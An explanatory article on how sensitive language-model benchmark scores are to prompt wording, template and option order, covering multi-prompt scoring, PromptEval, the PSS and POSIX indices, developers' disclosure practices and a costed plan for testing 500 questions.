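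Where the effects are small, measuring them may not be worth the effort. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Overall scores varied relatively little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is about five standard deviations above the lowest, so a 10-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 2 points, or five questions in a subject of average size.

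The reply is that nobody knows an effect is small until someone has measured it, and that many answers can change while the average stays steady. This is a good argument for measuring sensitivity once for each kind of model and test, but a weaker one for repeating the measurement with every release.

A developer could also improve a published sensitivity figure by training a model on the standard set of variants until its answers stopped changing, without making it any steadier on other wordings. In Sadrieh's experiments, penalties for inconsistency worked only on the kinds of task used in training, which suggests that the risk is realistic. Keeping some variants secret would help, but Ulurmak and Kurban point out that private test items are harder for outsiders to audit, while published ones lose their value sooner.

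These objections count against requiring every developer to run a large set of prompts for every test, but they have little force against disclosing the set-up, which takes almost no effort. Measuring sensitivity is most worthwhile when a decision depends on a small gap between scores, when users will write their own prompts, or when someone will act on a single answer.

### Testing on many prompts

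Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary of many prompts depends on who will use it. A company that puts its customers' text into one fixed template can search for the best template, so it needs the maximum score. A developer describing a new model should report the average over all the templates. For a product that handles many kinds of request, they combine the two:

combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)].

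On an LMENTRY task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a maximum score of 0.74 across prompts and an average of 0.17. Its combined score is the maximum multiplied by 1 minus the gap between the maximum and the average, which gives 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. A steadier model with a maximum of 0.50 and an average of 0.45 would rank higher, at 0.48. But readers who see only 0.32 can't tell whether the model is weak with every prompt or strong with a few, so evaluations should report the maximum and average beside the combined score.

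The maximum score also rises as a tester tries more templates, partly through luck. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the chosen template on new examples.

They also show how to estimate the average score without running every instruction on every example. For the OpenAI models, they gave each example one randomly chosen instruction, then repeated this 20 times. Even one pass gives an unbiased estimate of the average over the instructions, with as many model calls as an ordinary run. It can't show how much scores differ between instructions, because each instruction gets only a few examples.

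*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting three figures for a set of paraphrases: the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, its average accuracy, and the share it gets right in at least one wording. These are easier to interpret than a combined score. The gap between the first and last figures is the share of questions the model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others.

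### Estimating the spread from a few runs

Testing 500 questions with 100 templates takes 50,000 calls. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates all 100 templates' scores from a small fraction of those calls. With 1,000 calls, for example, it would test each template on ten questions and each question with two templates.

Ten questions are too few to score a template directly, so PromptEval uses what the other templates reveal about each question's difficulty. It borrows a formula from educational testing:

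*P*(right) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *β<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>),

where *θ<sub>i</sub>* describes how helpful template *i* is and *β<sub>j</sub>* how difficult question *j* is. On a question with a difficulty of 0, a template with a value of 0 gives a 50% chance of success and one with a value of 1 gives 73%. On a question with a difficulty of 2, the same templates give 12% and 27%.

The software finds the values that best fit the observed answers. It then estimates a score for each template by combining the real results on the questions tried with predicted results on the rest. Sorting the 100 estimated scores gives their quantiles. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user without that skill might get. The reading of the 5% quantile depends on the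 set of templates, since software-generated templates may look nothing like what inexperienced users type.

On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the performance quantiles accurately with as many model calls as two ordinary runs. The extreme quantiles were harder to estimate than the median and needed more calls, so the method saves the fewest calls for readers who want to know how low performance can fall.

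The formula also assumes that a helpful template helps on every question, but Sadrieh found that about half of the variation in individual results came from particular pairings of a phrasing and an example. Such effects partly cancel out over many questions, so PromptEval can still estimate a template's average well, but it can't show which answers would change.

Maia Polo and colleagues found no template that consistently suited all the models they tested, even within one subject. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore still favour one of them.

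### Sensitivity indices

An index reduces sensitivity to one number. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, define one called PromptSensiScore, or PSS. For each question, it is the average difference in correctness between all pairs of prompts. If *c* of *m* prompts produce a right answer, the score for that question is

*c*(*m* − *c*) / [*m*(*m* − 1)/2],

and PSS is the average over all the questions. With 12 prompts, a question that goes wrong under only one of them scores 11/66, or 0.17, and a question that goes wrong under six scores 36/66, or 0.55.

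Zhuo and colleagues generally count a model as highly robust if its PSS is below 0.1, though they note that some uses, such as coding assistants, may need more robustness. Two models can both have a PSS of 0.1 even if one fails under a single prompt on 60% of the questions and the other fails under half the prompts on 18% of them.

Chance can also produce a PSS near 0.1. If a model has an independent 95% chance of being right on every attempt, two attempts will differ in correctness 9.5% of the time even if changing the prompt has no effect. Zhuo and colleagues limited this problem by always taking the most probable token. For models that sample their replies, a tester should also compute the PSS over repeats of the same prompt and report both values.

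The brittleness score in Romanou and colleagues' newer Brittlebench uses nearly the same information but expresses it as a share of total variance, which also depends on accuracy. PSS is easier to interpret because it is the chance that two prompts give results that differ in correctness.

Neither measure detects a switch from one wrong answer to another. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, designed an index that does, by comparing probabilities instead of correctness. Take *N* equivalent prompts *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>N</sub>* and the model's replies *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>N</sub>*, where *L<sub>j</sub>* is the number of tokens in reply *y<sub>j</sub>*. The index for one question is

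*ψ* = 1/[*N*(*N* − 1)] × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (1/*L<sub>j</sub>*) |log [*P*(*y<sub>j</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*) / *P*(*y<sub>j</sub>* | *x<sub>j</sub>*)]|.

*ψ* measures how much the log probability of a reply changes, per token, when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. Suppose a model answers "air" to two prompts, with a probability of 80% under one and 40% under the other. The answer is the same, so PSS is 0, but *ψ* is log 2, or 0.69. When two answers are nearly tied, the reply can change even though *ψ* is small. For example, if the probability of "air" falls from 51% to 49% and another answer takes the lead, *ψ* is only about 0.04.

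Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that changing the template mattered most on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrasing mattered most in open-ended writing. On MMLU, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had a sensitivity index of 0.81 for template changes and 0.14 for paraphrases. On open-ended requests, the figures were 0.16 and 0.66. The high template figure on MMLU may partly reflect the form of the reply, as in Liu and Chu's tests.

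POSIX also requires the probability of a given reply under a different prompt. Outsiders can't get this for models that return no token probabilities, including OpenAI's current models when they reason. POSIX also ignores correctness, so a model that confidently gives the same wrong answer every time looks ideal. Any sensitivity index therefore has to be reported alongside accuracy.

### What developers publish now

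Leading developers often average scores over repeated runs. Google DeepMind's February 2026 evaluation document, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports success on single attempts with default sampling, averaged over several trials for smaller benchmarks. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores for Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's system card are averages over five trials at maximum reasoning effort unless otherwise noted. Both companies took most rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications, so the comparisons still include differences in set-up between companies.

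Those differences can be much larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Fable 5 scored about 11.5% on a difficult coding test at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort. But more effort isn't always better. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026), which had listed "max" instead of "high" as the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one business simulation.

Some launch tables include error bars. Vellum, a software company, reproduces results for Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of scientific work, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But Fable 5's lead of 2.3 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is smaller than the standard error of either score.

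Readers can't calculate an error bar without knowing how many items a test has. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI didn't give the number of items in its internal hallucination test in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of about 2 points, so a change to 2% could easily be chance. With 5,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, and the change would need another explanation.

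In a revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Repeated runs in one setting can't establish it either, because they measure only chance variation. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, uses consistent prompts, temperature settings and grading criteria for every model, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This makes its scores more comparable than scores collected from several companies' reports, though the shared prompts may still suit some models better than others.

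Academic practice has been no better. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also found no safety-testing protocol that developers applied consistently to leading models. They consider interpretable evidence of this kind relevant to policy because of the EU's AI Act and assurance guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

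Ulurmak and Kurban's own minimum for any study is a list of five items:

- the exact prompt template
- the decoding settings, such as temperature
- the rule for ordering the items
- the number of prompt variants
- the rule for combining the results

They add that if reasonable changes to the prompt reverse a ranking, researchers should report that the ranking depends on the protocol instead of publishing one official order. For safety tests, they ask researchers to report further details, including what counts as harmful, what access an attacker has, how many attempts the attacker gets, and how the judge treats partial compliance.

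The five items leave out three things that can change a score substantially. Researchers should also publish the number of identical repeats, because without repeats readers can't separate the effect of a variant from chance. They should name the grader, since changing it alone can move accuracy by tens of points. For current models, they should report reasoning effort and the available tools, which matter more than temperature, a setting that testers can no longer set on many of these models.

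### A plan for a test of 500 questions

Suppose a tester has 500 multiple-choice questions and wants to know how much the order of the options affects a model's answers. The first run, in the original order, can count towards both sets of five runs.

| Requests | Calls | What the result tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 500 | Accuracy in one order, with a margin of about 3.5 points if the score is 80% |
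| Five runs in the same order | 2,500 | How often answers change by chance, and a somewhat more precise accuracy |
| Five runs in different orders | 2,500 | How often answers change through chance and order together |
| Both sets, sharing the first run | 4,500 | How much the order adds to chance |

Suppose the model gets 400 questions right in the first run. Of these, 360 stay right in all five runs with the same order, a retention of 90%, and 340 stay right in all five orders, a retention of 85%. A tester who ran only the reorderings would report that 15% of correct answers were lost, and readers might attribute the whole loss to the order, although 10% were lost without any reordering.

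The remaining 5 points are uncertain too. If 40 answers failed only in the reordered set and 20 failed only in the same-order set, the paired margin of error is about 3.8 points. The order probably matters, but its true effect could be from about 1 to 9 points. To save money, the tester could do the eight extra runs on a random 100 of the questions, which would cut the total to 1,300 calls. But the margin would grow to about 8 points, too wide to detect a 5-point effect.

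The tester can also report the three accuracy figures from *Same Question, Different Answers* for the reordered set. For example, the model might answer 340 questions correctly in every order (68%), 430 in at least one order (86%), and an average of 395 per run (79%). The 79% is most relevant to someone who will use the model once per question in an unpredictable order, and the 68% to someone who needs answers that are correct in every order tested.

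The cost is modest for short questions. Agentpedia lists Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens. If each reply takes 2,000 tokens, including reasoning, all 4,500 calls produce 9 million tokens and cost about $450, plus a little for the prompts. With an agent that costs $20 per task, the same plan would cost $90,000, compared with $10,000 for a single run. For such a test, repeating a sample of tasks and reporting a wide margin of error makes more sense than requiring the full plan.

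### When repeating a prompt is fair

A developer who finds that two copies of a prompt work better than one has good reason to use two copies in a product. Users will benefit as long as the product also sends the prompt twice. The developer should confirm the gain on questions that weren't used to choose the format, and should check how many answers were right with one copy but wrong with two.

Comparisons between models are harder. Suppose model A scores 78% with one copy and 82% with two, while model B scores 80% and 81%.

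| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Both with one copy | B leads by 2 points |
| Both with two copies | A leads by 1 point |
| A with two copies, B with one | A leads by 2 points |

All of these scores are accurate, but the last comparison is unfair unless the table discloses the difference in prompts, because model A's improvement came partly from the prompt. The other two comparisons are fair, but they apply to different uses. If gaps this small are real, a buyer who will send plain prompts should choose B, and one willing to pay for two copies of each prompt should choose A.

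Using the best format for each model can also be fair, if the tester searches equally hard for both. Trying ten formats for one model and one for the other gives the first model nine extra chances to score well by luck. The tester should also report how many tokens each format uses, since including a second copy of the prompt doubles the input.

The same rules apply to other aids, such as the harness, which is the software and tools through which a model works on a task. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. The higher score shows what the model can do with that support, but it would be unfair to compare it with another model's score from the standard harness.

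A set-up that customers can't use is a poor basis for comparing products, even when the developer discloses it. OpenAI first listed its older model GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% on an internal cybersecurity test, then at 11.5%. It later told Forlini that it was looking into restoring the lower figure, because the higher one came from a reasoning level it didn't sell.
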